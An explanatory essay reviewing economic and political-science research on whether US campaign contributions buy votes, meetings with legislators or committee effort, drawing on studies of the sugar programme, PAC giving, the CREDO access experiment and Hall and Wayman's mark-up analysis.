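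Grier and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because some researchers use broader measures than others. Those who compare broad measures, such as total business contributions and scores from business groups, tend to find little once they use fixed effects, while those who look at one issue where an industry has an obvious financial interest tend to find that money matters. Grier and colleagues admit that this explanation doesn't fit every study and call it "a good first pass".

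The tallies in the 2003 review fit this quite well, even though most of the studies reviewed didn't use fixed effects. In studies that the review lists as covering a variety of issues, 15% of the estimates support vote buying (40 of 274). In studies of a named subject, such as dairy subsidies, trucking or banking, 42% do (84 of 198). Stratmann's three studies account for some of the difference, but the share is still 35% without them. However, one study of gun control found no effect in any of its five estimates, and the number of estimates supporting vote buying in studies of farming ranges from none out of four, in one that also covered tax, to eight out of ten.

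Studies of broad voting scores and studies of single votes get different results partly because a broad score dilutes the effect of a contribution on any one vote. Suppose a contribution from dairy farmers makes a member 20 percentage points more likely to support dairy subsidies. If a researcher uses a score that covers 20 votes, and only one of them is about dairy, the member's score will rise by just one point on average. If dairy money is also a small part of the member's total business contributions, most of the variation in that total will come from companies with no stake in dairy policy. The researcher will probably find no effect, even though the contribution influenced the dairy vote. So the null results from broad scores don't contradict the positive results from single votes.

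Researchers don't choose single votes at random, though. The sugar votes attracted attention because both the contributions and the result had changed dramatically. A vote where heavy industry contributions had no apparent effect is a less appealing subject. The narrow studies therefore show that contributions can change votes, but not how often they do. They also tend to cover issues that few voters follow, which may matter more than how narrow the issues are.

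### When money might move a whole party

Most of these studies compare members who got more money with members who got less, so they would miss contributions that changed how a whole party voted. Suppose an industry gives generously to a party's committees and leaders, and the leaders make the industry's bill party policy. All 220 of the party's members vote for it, including 150 who have never received money from the industry. A researcher who compared members of the same party would find that recipients and non-recipients voted alike, and would conclude that money had no effect.

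This argument has become more relevant as Congress has polarised. If members rarely break with their party, a donor has few individual votes to buy, and changing the party's position is worth far more than changing one member's mind. In the Chamber of Commerce regressions, replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised a district's score by 33 to 41 points, while an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised it by at most two. Parties have also become more useful to donors since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that parties can spend unlimited amounts in coordination with their candidates.

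There is less evidence for the argument than its logic might suggest. Ansolabehere and colleagues considered whether the large effect of party was really due to party money. They report that earlier research found no association between members' party loyalty and how much the party spent on their campaigns. Parties put their money into close races and didn't reward loyal members, so it is unlikely that they were buying members' obedience. But the research is more than 20 years old, and it doesn't settle whether donors influence what leaders ask members to do.

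The positive findings about individual members fit the argument in one respect, because several come from votes in which members defied their leaders or their party. Grier and colleagues describe the sugar amendments as a rank-and-file rebellion. Agriculture Committee leaders opposed the amendments, no House leaders changed their votes, and the industry concentrated its extra money on ordinary members, some of whom then gave up the rebellion. The Democrats in the Dodd-Frank study also broke with most of their party. On a strict party-line vote, there would have been few such members to fund, and a donor who wanted to change the result would have had to persuade the leaders before the vote.

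## What do donors get back, and why do they give so little?

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in US politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year. If donors had earned a normal return, they would have got back $300 million at most, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. Investors usually put more money into anything with high returns until those returns fall, so if contributions secured policies worth billions, companies should have given far more than they did.

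Both campaigns and government have become much more expensive since then. In the 2000 elections, candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Ansolabehere and colleagues compared several industries' contributions with the government money at stake for them.

| Industry | Contributions, 2000 elections | Government money at stake | Government money per dollar given |
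|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | $10,000 |
| Crop producers | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | $6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | $770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | $50 |

The contribution caps don't explain why these industries gave so little. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 cap, and the average was $1,700. PACs could have given about six times as much to the same candidates. Four in ten Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

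The ratios in the table exaggerate the puzzle, because the government would have bought weapons even if contractors had given nothing. The contributions should be compared with the extra profit they brought in. If they won the contractors 0.1% more business at a profit margin of 10%, the extra profit would be $13.4 million, almost exactly what the contractors gave. Defence companies could therefore be giving a sensible amount for very little influence.

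Sugar is harder to explain this way, because the industry's protection lasts only as long as Congress keeps voting for it. If Stratmann was right that contributions saved the programme in 1985, the industry gave $192,000 and got more than $5 billion over five years.

### Giving as participation

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors aren't trying to buy anything. People give to campaigns for much the same reasons they give to charity: they care about the cause, a friend asked them, or they enjoy taking part. In 2000, individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion. Some 21 million people gave an average of about $115, which is too little to buy a favour. Individuals' share of the money going to congressional candidates rose from 55% in 2002 to 77% in 2020, according to *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022).

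Giving should rise with people's incomes if it is mostly participation, and with the amount of government money at stake if it is mostly investment. Ansolabehere and colleagues tested this on elections for governor from 1976 to 2000, comparing each state with itself over time. When income per head grew by 1%, campaign spending per head grew by about 1.2%. Growth in state government spending made no detectable difference once they controlled for income, but that estimate was imprecise enough to also fit a rise in campaign spending of about 0.5% for every 1% of growth in state spending.

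Top executives of large companies should have known if contributions were a bargain. In one study, 94 of them at 12 companies gave about 0.05% of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income spent on campaigns.

The participation account fits most of the money but not the behaviour of company PACs, which give more to party leaders and committee chairs and adjust their gifts to a candidate's chances of winning. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept this, and suggest that these PACs may get small benefits for their small gifts, perhaps earning an ordinary return of 20% or so. PACs can't demand much because candidates have other sources of money. In the 1990s, PACs supplied 46% of campaign funds in safe House seats but only 31% in close races. Candidates who needed more money got most of it from individuals.

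### A high price or a low one

Companies might also give little because legislators want more than companies are willing to pay. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built a model of trade policy in which politicians care about both contributions and the welfare of voters. The government chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

where C is the total contributions from industry lobbies, W is the welfare of the whole population, including the people who own the industries, and a is how much the government cares about a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If a is zero, the government sells policy to the highest bidder. The larger a is, the more a lobby has to pay for a policy that harms the public.

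Suppose a tariff would cost consumers $3 million and earn producers $2 million, a net loss to the country of $1 million. If a is 1, the producers can get the tariff for just over $1 million and still profit. If a is 50, the government wants $50 million for a policy worth $2 million to the producers, so they don't buy it.

In *Protection for Sale*, Goldberg and Maggi (1997) tested the model on US trade barriers in 1983 and estimated that *a* was between 50 and 88. Even at 50, the government would refuse $49 in contributions if taking it meant $1 of net harm to the public. This would solve Tullock's puzzle, because donors would have to pay far more for most harmful policies than those policies were worth to them.

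But Goldberg and Maggi inferred this weight from how much protection industries received, and had no evidence of politicians turning money down. The United States had low trade barriers on average, and in this model a government that cares a lot about public welfare will keep barriers low. But barriers can also be low for reasons the model leaves out, such as treaties with other countries. *Empirical evidence on the Grossman-Helpman model* raises the related objection that researchers testing the model usually allow for "other reasons" for protection in a way that conflicts with the model's account of what the government wants.

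The sugar programme doesn't fit the estimate. According to official figures for 1998, it cost consumers $2 billion and benefited the industry by about $1 billion, a net loss of $1 billion a year. With a weight of 50 on public welfare, Congress would have wanted $50 billion a year in contributions to keep the programme, but the industry gave $2.8 million over two years. Either Congress cares much less about public welfare when it votes on sugar, or something besides contributions keeps the programme going.

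Other economists argue instead that policy is cheap because legislators compete to sell it. Suppose a donor needs one more vote, and ten legislators could each supply it without their voters noticing. If one asks for $50,000, another can offer the same vote for $40,000, and the price keeps falling until it barely covers the trouble of voting, so the donor gets a valuable policy for very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues object that such bargains should attract many new donors, yet most companies and people give nothing. Their objection is weaker for an issue like sugar, where each consumer loses too little to start donating.

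If companies were buying policy cheaply, their share prices should react when the rules on corporate giving change. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda, 2004) tested this on about 450 large companies. The rule changes included a surprise decision in 1975 that let company PACs raise money widely from their own employees, and a ban on unlimited gifts to parties, known as soft money, which ended roughly $300 million in corporate contributions. If a company with annual profits of $5 billion had been earning $100 million of them from its contributions, losing that income should have cut its value by about 2%. But the study found no apparent effect on the companies that gave most.

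This is good evidence that investors didn't expect donors as a group to lose much. It's weaker evidence that the money bought nothing, since investors may have expected companies to find another way to spend it. A ban also applies to rivals, so companies that gave mainly to cancel out each other's influence could all stop without losing anything.

### Threats that cost nothing

Legislators may also respond to the threat of contributions to their opponents. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, start from the fact that a candidate's chances depend on the gap between her spending and her opponent's, so a dollar for her opponent hurts her as much as a dollar for her helps. If a group offers her $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses, refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent. The group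 therefore gets $12,000 worth of support for $2,000. In a close race, the group may be able to win both candidates' support by threatening each of them, without paying either.

To see whether threats could explain the sugar programme, Chamon and Kaplan looked at the industry's 17 PACs in the 1998 elections. These PACs gave $1.2 million to House candidates, and 11 of them still had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any member who crossed the industry. Across all 435 seats, that threat adds up to $48 million, 40 times what the PACs actually gave. When they also count threats against losing candidates, Chamon and Kaplan estimate that the industry's return is about ten to one, rather than about a thousand to one.

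However, this counts the same reserves 435 times. The 17 PACs had about $800,000 left in total, enough to carry out the threat in full against only seven members. When 206 members voted to cut the sugar programme in 2013, the industry couldn't have punished more than a small fraction of them on that scale. The threat can still work on a member who fears being among the few punished, but it works best when hardly anyone is inclined to resist. A super PAC can make the threat more credible, because there is no cap on what it can spend against a candidate.

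Chamon and Kaplan tested the theory on House elections from 1984 to 1990. They separated partisan PACs, which gave at least 75% of their money to one party, from the rest, which they assumed wanted favours and didn't care who won. According to standard models, these other PACs should fund both candidates in a very close race. But in races where the winner got 51% or less, only 7% of their money went on gifts that cancelled each other out. They also gave more to safe winners, who received an average of $182,000 from them, than to candidates in the closest races, who received $138,000. Partisan PACs gave more to candidates in the closest races.

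The threat theory predicts these patterns, but a company that just wanted meetings would behave in much the same way. It would fund people who were sure to be in office, and wouldn't risk annoying them by funding their opponents. The more direct evidence of threats is anecdotal. Tobacco PACs split their money almost evenly between the parties in 1990. After Democrats backed laws and lawsuits against the industry, the Democratic share fell to 21% by 1998, while total contributions almost quadrupled. The industry was clearly willing to punish a party, though this didn't stop the lawsuits.

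### Executives and shareholders

The people who direct a company's political donations may have their own reasons for giving. In *Corporate Political Donations*, Aggarwal, Meschke and Wang (2012) studied companies' federal donations from 1991 to 2004 and found that each extra $10,000 was associated with annual returns 0.074 percentage points lower. They argue that companies that donate tend to have spare cash and managers whom shareholders don't control well.

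For a company worth $1 billion, 0.074% is $740,000 a year. A $10,000 donation can hardly have caused a loss of that size, so something else probably explains the link. Poorly managed companies might donate more, as Aggarwal and colleagues suggest, or companies in trouble might turn to politicians for help. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that donations reliably make money for shareholders.

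Shareholders can also influence a company's giving. *Investing in influence* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2025) found that after a large investor, such as an asset manager, bought more than 1% of a company's shares, the company's PAC became 31% more likely to fund a politician whom the investor's own PAC supported.

The investor might have chosen the company because their political interests were already converging, so Bertrand and colleagues looked separately at index funds, which buy shares in a company because it has joined a stock market index such as the S&P 500. They found the same pattern. The companies changed their giving, while the investors' giving stayed more stable. The effect was stronger when managers faced a contentious shareholder vote and might need the investor's support, and stronger still after the investor got a seat on the board.

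Companies also moved money away from the politicians who mattered most to their business. If a gift to a relevant committee member earned a company hundreds of times its cost, managers who moved that money to please one shareholder would be giving up a lot of profit. They moved it anyway, which suggests they didn't think they were giving up much.

### What investors think a friendly winner is worth

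Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch offer the broadest estimate of what a company gains when a politician it has funded takes office. They compared companies whose candidates barely won with companies whose candidates barely lost, using data on almost 150,000 contributions between 1980 and 2010. The estimated gain was 0.05% of the company's value, according to Kellogg Insight, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the result did not change when they looked separately at large companies, at Senate races or at elections after the Supreme Court freed corporate election spending in 2010.

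But even their upper limit, 0.3% of a company's value, is large compared with a contribution. For a company worth $100 billion, it is 30,000 times a $10,000 gift. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A gain of 0.05% would be worth $500,000 to it. So the study rules out that each friendly winner adds noticeably to a typical company's value, but it doesn't rule out an enormous rate of return on contributions.

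Even an enormous return wouldn't necessarily lead companies to give more, because PAC money comes from employees' own money. Suppose the chief executive of the median company owns 0.1% of its shares. If the PAC's gifts raise the company's value by $500,000, her shares gain $500. If she had given the PAC $1,000, she would be $500 worse off, even though the company had done well. This partly answers Tullock's question, but it can't explain why companies don't spend more through super PACs, which they can fund directly.

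Akey got a much larger estimate from close special elections. In the published version of his study (2015), share returns after the election were 3% higher for companies that had funded the winner than for those that had funded the loser. Links to members of powerful committees, such as those that handle spending and tax, were worth the most. Special elections usually happen one at a time, so a change in share prices is easier to trace to a particular race than in November of an election year, when investors are reacting to hundreds of results at once.

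The two findings could both be right if most contributions are routine and a few come from companies with close ties to the candidate. If one in ten links between a company and a candidate were worth 3% of the company's value and the rest were worth nothing, the average would be 0.3%, just within the range that Fowler and his co-authors couldn't rule out. Companies that contribute in a special election may be more likely to have such ties.

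But Akey's estimate can't apply to contributions in general. The average company PAC in Bertrand and colleagues' data funded 39 politicians per cycle, and at 3% each they would account for more than the company's entire value. His evidence also comes from very few races. A 2013 draft of his paper used 97 companies and 13 close special elections, only one of them for the Senate. Most of the gap in that draft came from losses among companies that had backed the loser. He found no such gap in special elections that weren't close, which makes the result more credible, but with only 13 races, unrelated news about a handful of industries could have affected it. The Fowler estimate is the better guide to an ordinary contribution.

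Investors seem to care which party holds power. When Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, the Democrats gained control of the Senate. *The Jeffords Effect* reports that changes in companies' market values were related to whether and how much they had given to the politicians who gained or lost power. But companies tend to fund the party whose policies suit them, so a company could lose value when that party lost the Senate even if its contributions had bought nothing.

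### What a gift can signal

Akey doesn't think a few thousand dollars could produce gains as large as those he found. He treats a contribution as a sign of a wider relationship that also includes lobbyists and former government employees on the payroll. Companies in his draft spent $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to a sitting member of Congress, and the two kinds of spending focused on the same policy areas. Interest groups as a whole spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997 and 1998, according to Ansolabehere and colleagues. Tullock's comparison counts only campaign money, which is part of why there seems to be so little money in politics.

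Some people outside politics notice contributions. Kellogg Insight mentions that a company may want to show investors it will fight new regulation. Managers may want to show a large shareholder that they support the same politicians. Executives may also give because they enjoy fundraising events with famous politicians and want to keep being invited.

A contribution can earn a company money through policy only if it buys access, the access changes what the official does, and that changes policy in the company's favour. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* quotes Fowler and his co-authors on these steps, though the Council is a trade group with an interest in defending PACs. If each step worked one time in four, only one contribution in 64 would pay off.

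The gift only has to help with the first step. A legislator who receives $2,000 from a company's PAC learns that the company has an interest in her work and may give again before the next election. The company's lobbyist can then ask her office for a meeting.

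## Do contributions buy meetings with legislators and senior staff?

Members of Congress can't meet everyone who asks. A congressional commission in the late 1970s found that the average House member spent 1.1% of the working week with interest group representatives (Liu 2022, *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*). In a 60-hour week, that is about 40 minutes. An office has to choose who gets that time, and favouring donors is an easy rule to follow.

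Selling access is also safer than selling a vote. Votes are public, and a member who votes against her district can lose her seat. A meeting commits her to nothing, and setting one up is not an official act under bribery law. Voters rarely hear about meetings, because most lobbyists don't have to report whom they met. She can also truthfully say that she meets many people who have never given her anything. Thomas Downey, a former congressman, said that money can't determine a legislator's position on an issue but will "definitely buy you some access" (quoted in Cotton 2007, *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access*).

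An office might prefer donors even if it isn't trying to raise money from them. Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators may expect donors to share their outlook, or to care or know more about an issue. People who have given only to other politicians can benefit too, because they might later give to this member or her opponent.

### What a gift might tell a legislator

Austen-Smith (1995), in *Campaign Contributions and Access*, modeled the relationship between contributions and access. In the model, a legislator is unsure what a policy would do, and interest groups have private information about it. She can't check what they tell her, so she has to decide whom to believe. A group that shares her aims has little reason to mislead her, but a group with different aims will say the facts support its position whether or not they do.

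One of the firmest findings about contributions is that groups give more to legislators who share their views. If contributions bought access and a legislator knew what each group wanted, the opposite should happen. She would hear from like-minded groups for free, because their advice is useful to her, and the others would have to pay. Contributions would then come mostly from groups that disagree with her.

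Austen-Smith therefore dropped the assumption that legislators know what donors want. If every group asking for a meeting says it is on a legislator's side, a contribution can help her work out which groups are telling the truth. A like-minded group can expect her to act on what it tells her, which makes a meeting worth paying for. Groups then give to friendly legislators, as they do in reality. A contribution is a reliable signal only if hostile groups don't find it worthwhile to give too, and a group that passed as an ally might have a lot to gain.

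Cotton doubts that legislators are often unsure what a donor wants. He also points out that the meeting itself has no effect in this model, because every group will say that the facts favour it and the legislator learns only from the size of the gift. He makes the same criticism of a similar model in Lohmann's *Information, Access, and Contributions* (1995). Lobbyists, however, say that they pay for a chance to make their case.

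In Cotton's own model, groups have evidence that the legislator can check, such as cost figures or test results. Each group knows how strong its evidence is and decides how much to give. The legislator meets the biggest donors, looks at their evidence and chooses the policy she thinks is best. Suppose one group wants a policy of +1 and its rival wants −1, and the best policy equals the strength of the first group's evidence minus the strength of its rival's. If those strengths are 0.7 and 0.4, the best policy is 0.3.

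If a group with weak evidence bluffs by giving a lot, it will probably get a meeting, where the legislator will see how weak the evidence is, and the group will have wasted its money. If a group with strong evidence gives too little, it may not get a meeting, and the legislator will take the small gift as a sign of a weak case. Groups with better evidence therefore give more, and a legislator who understands this can judge even the groups she doesn't meet. She still has to meet some groups, because otherwise bluffing would carry no risk, so she would learn nothing from gifts and groups would stop giving.

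In this model, selling access leads to better policy, and capping contributions makes policy worse. Under a cap, all the groups with strong evidence give the maximum, so the legislator can't tell them apart unless she meets them. The current cap would rarely cause this problem if most PACs still give far less than it allows, as they did in 2000.

The bigger weakness is that some groups can't afford to give. A legislator can allow for this if she knows a group is poor, but otherwise she may mistake a poor group with excellent evidence for a rich group with a bad case, and policy can then favor the rich. A legislator who cares enough about money may also sell policy itself, which brings in more than selling access. Using a later version of the model in *Pay-to-Play Politics*, Cotton (2010) found that rich groups get more access but aren't necessarily better off, because the politician extracts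 more money from them. These results are all theoretical and don't show that real groups with better evidence give more.

### The experiment with 191 House offices

The best evidence that donors get better meetings comes from an experiment by Kalla and Broockman. CREDO Action, a group with about 3.5 million members, wanted representatives to co-sponsor the chemical ban, and in the summer of 2013 it approached all those in one party who hadn't already done so. In each district, it first recruited about a dozen supporters who had given to political campaigns and warned them that it might tell the office about their giving. It then told a random third of the 191 House offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest that they were constituents.

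To make the two sets of offices comparable, Kalla and Broockman matched them on characteristics such as the member's ideology, seniority and environmental voting record. Every email asked for a 30-minute meeting, in person or by phone, with the member or, failing that, an aide such as the chief of staff. An office that didn't answer got one reminder, and Kalla and Broockman counted three weeks of silence as a refusal. CREDO's staff answered offices' questions from a script to avoid treating the two sets differently.

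The table shows the most senior person each office offered. Kalla and Broockman had settled the ranking before they looked at any results.

| Most senior person offered | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 3 (2.4%) | 5 (7.8%) |
| Chief of staff | 0 (0%) | 3 (4.7%) |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 4 (3.1%) | 4 (6.2%) |
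| Legislative assistant or district director | 32 (25.2%) | 12 (18.8%) |
| Other local staff | 16 (12.6%) | 7 (10.9%) |
| No meeting | 72 (56.7%) | 33 (51.6%) |

Congressional offices offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff in 12.5% of cases when the attendees were described as donors, compared with 2.4% when they were described as constituents. Including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff raises the figures to 18.8% and 5.5%. Gaps this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the word "donors" made no difference. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance 7% of the time.

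Donors were about as likely as constituents to get a meeting (48.4% versus 43.3%). (One sentence in the article reports the refusal rates as acceptance rates, but its table is correct.) The main effect was on who attended. Among the offices that agreed to meet, 12 of 31 offered donors someone senior, compared with seven of 55 for constituents.

The finding depends on only eight or nine extra meetings. Twelve of the 64 offices offered donors someone senior, and three or four would have done so if they had treated donors like constituents. Donors almost certainly had an advantage, but its size is very uncertain. A rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere between 3 and 24 percentage points.

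The emails mentioned no particular gift, so the offices had none to repay. Kalla and Broockman think handing a member a large cheque would have at least as much effect. That is plausible, but CREDO's email was unusual because CREDO had never before mentioned its members' donations in such a request. An office might have taken the word "donors" as a hint about future money. In *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a summary of the experiment, Kalla and Broockman accept that some offices may even have seen it as an implicit threat. An office might react less to a company whose PAC gives the same amount every year and never mentions its donations.

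The experiment covered only one party, one group and one bill. CREDO probably considered the offices friendly, since the emails said the visitors would explain why the member's "base" wanted him to co-sponsor the bill. The results don't show that donors could get a senior meeting with a member who opposed them.

The experiment also detected no effect on co-sponsorship. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion from each of the two sets of offices, and several of their offices had never answered CREDO's emails. With so few co-sponsors, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

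### Local councils and foreign lobbyists

A larger experiment in local government found no advantage for donors. In May 2019, researchers emailed one council member in each of 1,392 municipalities across five states and asked for a copy of every email the member had received in the past week. The sender was randomly described as either a "frequent voter" or a "frequent political donor". Donors were about one percentage point less likely to get a reply and about one point less likely to get the requested emails, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results make it unlikely that donors had an advantage of more than about four points on replies or three on getting the requested emails. Citing the state's public records law and mentioning a lawyer raised the reply rate by nine points.

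This result conflicts with Kalla and Broockman's less than it seems to. Kalla and Broockman also found that calling people donors made little difference to whether they got a response. The advantage was that donors met more senior people, which matters little for a records request because a clerk can send the emails as well as the mayor can. The law also requires most municipalities to answer such requests, whoever makes them. The experiment is good evidence that officials don't treat donors better in every routine dealing, but it provides little evidence about who gets a private meeting with a legislator.

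In a closer comparison, an experiment published in 2000, Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva varied whether meeting requests shown to congressional staff mentioned a PAC or a constituent, and found no preference for the PAC. CREDO's visitors all lived in or near the district, so both results make sense if offices put constituents first and then favour those who give. If so, a national group without local supporters might gain less from its contributions than CREDO's results suggest.

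Lobbyists for foreign clients leave better records than most because the Foreign Agents Registration Act makes them report both their contacts with officials and their campaign contributions. Liu used machine learning to find requests for access in thousands of these reports from 1998 to 2019 and classify each request as successful or not. Lobbyists asked for access almost exclusively to legislators they had given money to. Donors succeeded more often than non-donors, and they reached legislators more easily than they reached staff. But donors had an advantage only with legislators who shared their party and had similar views.

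Liu doesn't claim that the contributions caused the meetings. A lobbyist who used to work for a senator might both give to her campaign and get meetings easily because they are old friends. Few non-donors asked for meetings, so those who did may have been unusual. Still, money from the other party's lobbyists was less closely linked to meetings, which wouldn't be expected if legislators sold their time to anyone who paid. The results fit better with Austen-Smith's idea that a contribution helps a legislator recognise her allies, or with the simpler explanation that lobbyists give to people they already know.

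### Money that follows committee seats

Groups that lobby heavily tend to split their contributions between the parties, which makes sense if they want access to whoever is in charge. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi (2000), in *Are PAC Contributions and Lobbying Linked?*, looked at 6,124 interest groups in 1997 and 1998. Only about a fifth of them both lobbied and gave through a PAC, but these groups supplied 86% of all PAC contributions. Groups that spent at least six times as much on lobbying as on contributions divided their gifts fairly evenly between the parties. Groups that spent less on lobbying than on contributions were more than three times as lopsided in their giving.

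Donors also follow changes in power within a legislature. In the state legislatures that Fouirnaies and Hall studied, committee members received nearly four times as much from the industries their committee oversaw as other legislators did. Most of that gap arose because legislators who later joined these committees were already getting more money from those industries. When Fouirnaies and Hall compared the same legislators before and after they joined, the increase was about 25%.

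The increase was largest in industries that states regulate most heavily. Insurance companies gave a legislator roughly two and a half times as much after she joined a committee that dealt with insurance. Banks and agricultural donors gave about 60% more to new members of the committees that dealt with their industries, while defence companies, which depend mostly on the federal government, gave no more than before. Donors from unrelated industries changed their giving little or not at all, so the increases weren't just a response to a legislator's growing prominence.

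Powell's study with Justin Grimmer of members of Congress who lost their committee seats, described earlier, also suggests that contributions depend more on a legislator's current position than on friendship or shared beliefs.

Companies also pay for indirect influence. Fouirnaies and Hall found that gaining the power to assign colleagues to committees raised contributions to a legislator more than joining a typical policy committee did. This extra money disappeared in states that introduced term limits, although donors there still gave more to committee members. Donors probably expect quick results from a committee member but think it takes years to benefit from a relationship with the legislator who assigns the seats.

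None of this proves that the donors were paying for meetings. Committee members also amend and vote on bills at mark-up, so the donors could equally have been trying to influence those decisions.

### What different groups can expect

In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, describing visitors as donors produced about one extra senior meeting for every eight requests. Nobody told the offices how much the visitors had given, so small gifts may have been enough. But the visitors came in groups of about a dozen and a professional organiser made the request, so someone who gives $50 and writes alone shouldn't expect the same treatment. An advocacy group whose local supporters already give to campaigns could copy CREDO's approach at almost no cost, though the word "donors" would probably lose its effect if every group used it.

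Large donors probably do better at getting meetings, since they can give directly to the member and keep giving. The evidence is indirect and comes mainly from donors' own behaviour and Liu's correlations. Liu's results suggest that the advantage may be limited to friendly offices, some of which would have met the donor anyway. For example, a company that already sees a member's chief of staff every month might gain little extra access by contributing again.

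Access can also hurt the group that has it by changing how other legislators behave. Judd (2022), in *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking*, modelled a legislature in which members expect a group to influence any bill written by a politician it has access to. Suppose a moderate member holds the deciding vote and expects the group's influence to make that politician's next bill worse for her. She will then be more willing to accept the bill on offer now, even if it is worse for the group than the bill that would have been offered without that access. In this model, groups with centrist views can be worse off for having access to some centrist politicians.

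Groups with experts but no donors can still get meetings. More than four in ten offices offered CREDO's visitors a meeting when the offices thought the visitors were just constituents, mostly with legislative assistants or district directors. A legislative assistant who works on policy may be a good person to meet for a group that wants to explain a technical clause. The group would be at more of a disadvantage if it needed the member to use political influence on a bill, because donors found it easier to meet the people who could agree to that.

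Groups may also be able to offer legislators something other than money in exchange for access. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Tripathi argue that policy expertise, like a bloc of votes, can get a group access without a contribution. In Lohmann's model, groups whose interests match those of the legislator's constituents don't have to contribute either, because the legislator has no reason to doubt them. A legislator who knows that charities can't legally contribute also has no reason to treat the lack of a contribution as a sign of weak evidence, which reduces the problem that poor groups face in Cotton's model.

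Legislators still need campaign money, though. *Allocating Access for Information and Contributions* (Austen-Smith 1998) describes how they choose between giving time to groups with useful information and groups with money. If CREDO's donors got better meetings because offices assumed they were well informed, real experts should be able to get the same treatment by showing what they know. If offices were hoping for contributions, expertise would help them much less. Kalla and Broockman's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't include a group of experts for comparison.

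## Does money change bills before they reach a vote?

In the earlier example of 100 invented legislators, an industry gained no votes by funding 25 people who already agreed with it, because all 25 would have voted Yes anyway. But an industry may want more than votes. One of those 25 might attend every session of the committee mark-up, propose two amendments and have an aide spend a month negotiating over the text. Another might hold the same opinion but do nothing until the final vote, and the roll call would record both as a Yes.

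A donor can therefore try to buy a legislator's position, so that she supports something she would otherwise have opposed, or her effort, so that she does more for something she already supports. Effort should be cheaper, because a member who changes her position may have to explain it to her voters, while working harder for a cause they already associate with her mainly takes time. But a House member can employ only 18 permanent staff, so her office is short of time and has to ignore most bills. If she mildly supports both a dairy bill and a rail safety bill, and one aide has a free week, a modest contribution from dairy farmers could decide which bill the aide works on.

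### Why donors fund their friends

PACs give a lot of money to members who already agree with them and are almost certain to be re-elected. If PACs wanted to buy votes or win elections, most of this money would be wasted. Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, argued that the donations make sense if PACs want effort from members, since a group gains most when its firmest supporters are working hard. They described the aim as providing "incentives for supporters to act as agents".

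The theory also explains why PACs sometimes fund their opponents. A member who is certain to vote against a group might still skip a mark-up session or decide not to offer an amendment that is awkward for the group. Hall and Wayman expected this effect to be weaker.

They looked for both effects in committees, where fewer people are watching. Text that a committee adds to a bill is likely to survive, and a group that misses this chance will struggle to add its text later. Lobbyists can also help a friendly member at this stage by drafting amendments and speeches for her.

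### Three House committees

Hall and Wayman studied three bills from the early 1980s. Each involved billions of dollars and attracted a lot of attention, and earlier researchers had found that PAC money had little effect on floor votes on the same subjects. Hall and Wayman reasoned that if money mattered for these bills, it would probably matter for others too. Knowt's *Buying Time*, a set of study notes on their article, lists what they compared for each bill.

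| Bill and committee | Contributions counted | Rating used to tell friends from opponents | The district's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in milk price supports (Agriculture, 1982) | Dairy PACs | National Farmers' Union | Number of dairy cows |
| Job training programme (Education and Labor, 1982) | Unions, minus national business groups | The AFL-CIO's political arm | Federal spending on existing job schemes |
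| Deregulation of natural gas prices (Energy and Commerce, 1983-84) | Gas producers and in-state pipelines, minus interstate pipelines and distributors | Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group | Gas production, and the cost of higher prices to households |

To measure effort, Hall and Wayman interviewed the staff who had covered each bill for the two parties and read the committees' mark-up records. They combined six activities into one participation score for each member: attending, voting, speaking, offering amendments, helping to write the main text or a complete substitute for it, and negotiating behind the scenes. Their comparisons accounted for whether a member was new to the House, led the committee or a subcommittee, or sat on the subcommittee that handled the bill.

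In all three committees, supporters who got more money participated more. On the dairy and job training bills, the gap between the least-funded and best-funded supporters was about a quarter of the participation scale, larger than the gap between members who sat on the relevant subcommittee and those who didn't. A gap of 32% was the difference between simply showing up and being a major player on a bill. These figures compare the two extremes, so the difference between two typical supporters would be smaller.

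The effect was slightly weaker on the gas bill. Gas companies disagreed with each other about it, and members also had to think about households' fast-rising heating costs. Money given to opponents either made little difference or slightly reduced their activity, and Hall and Wayman called their evidence for a reduction "weak".

The participation score measures how much a member did, but not whether her efforts succeeded. A member could offer ten amendments and lose them all. PACs that give a lot are also likely to lobby hard, and Hall and Wayman accept that their estimates include the effects of lobbying. If a dairy group gives a member $5,000 and three ready-made amendments, the amendments may explain more of her activity at the mark-up than the money does.

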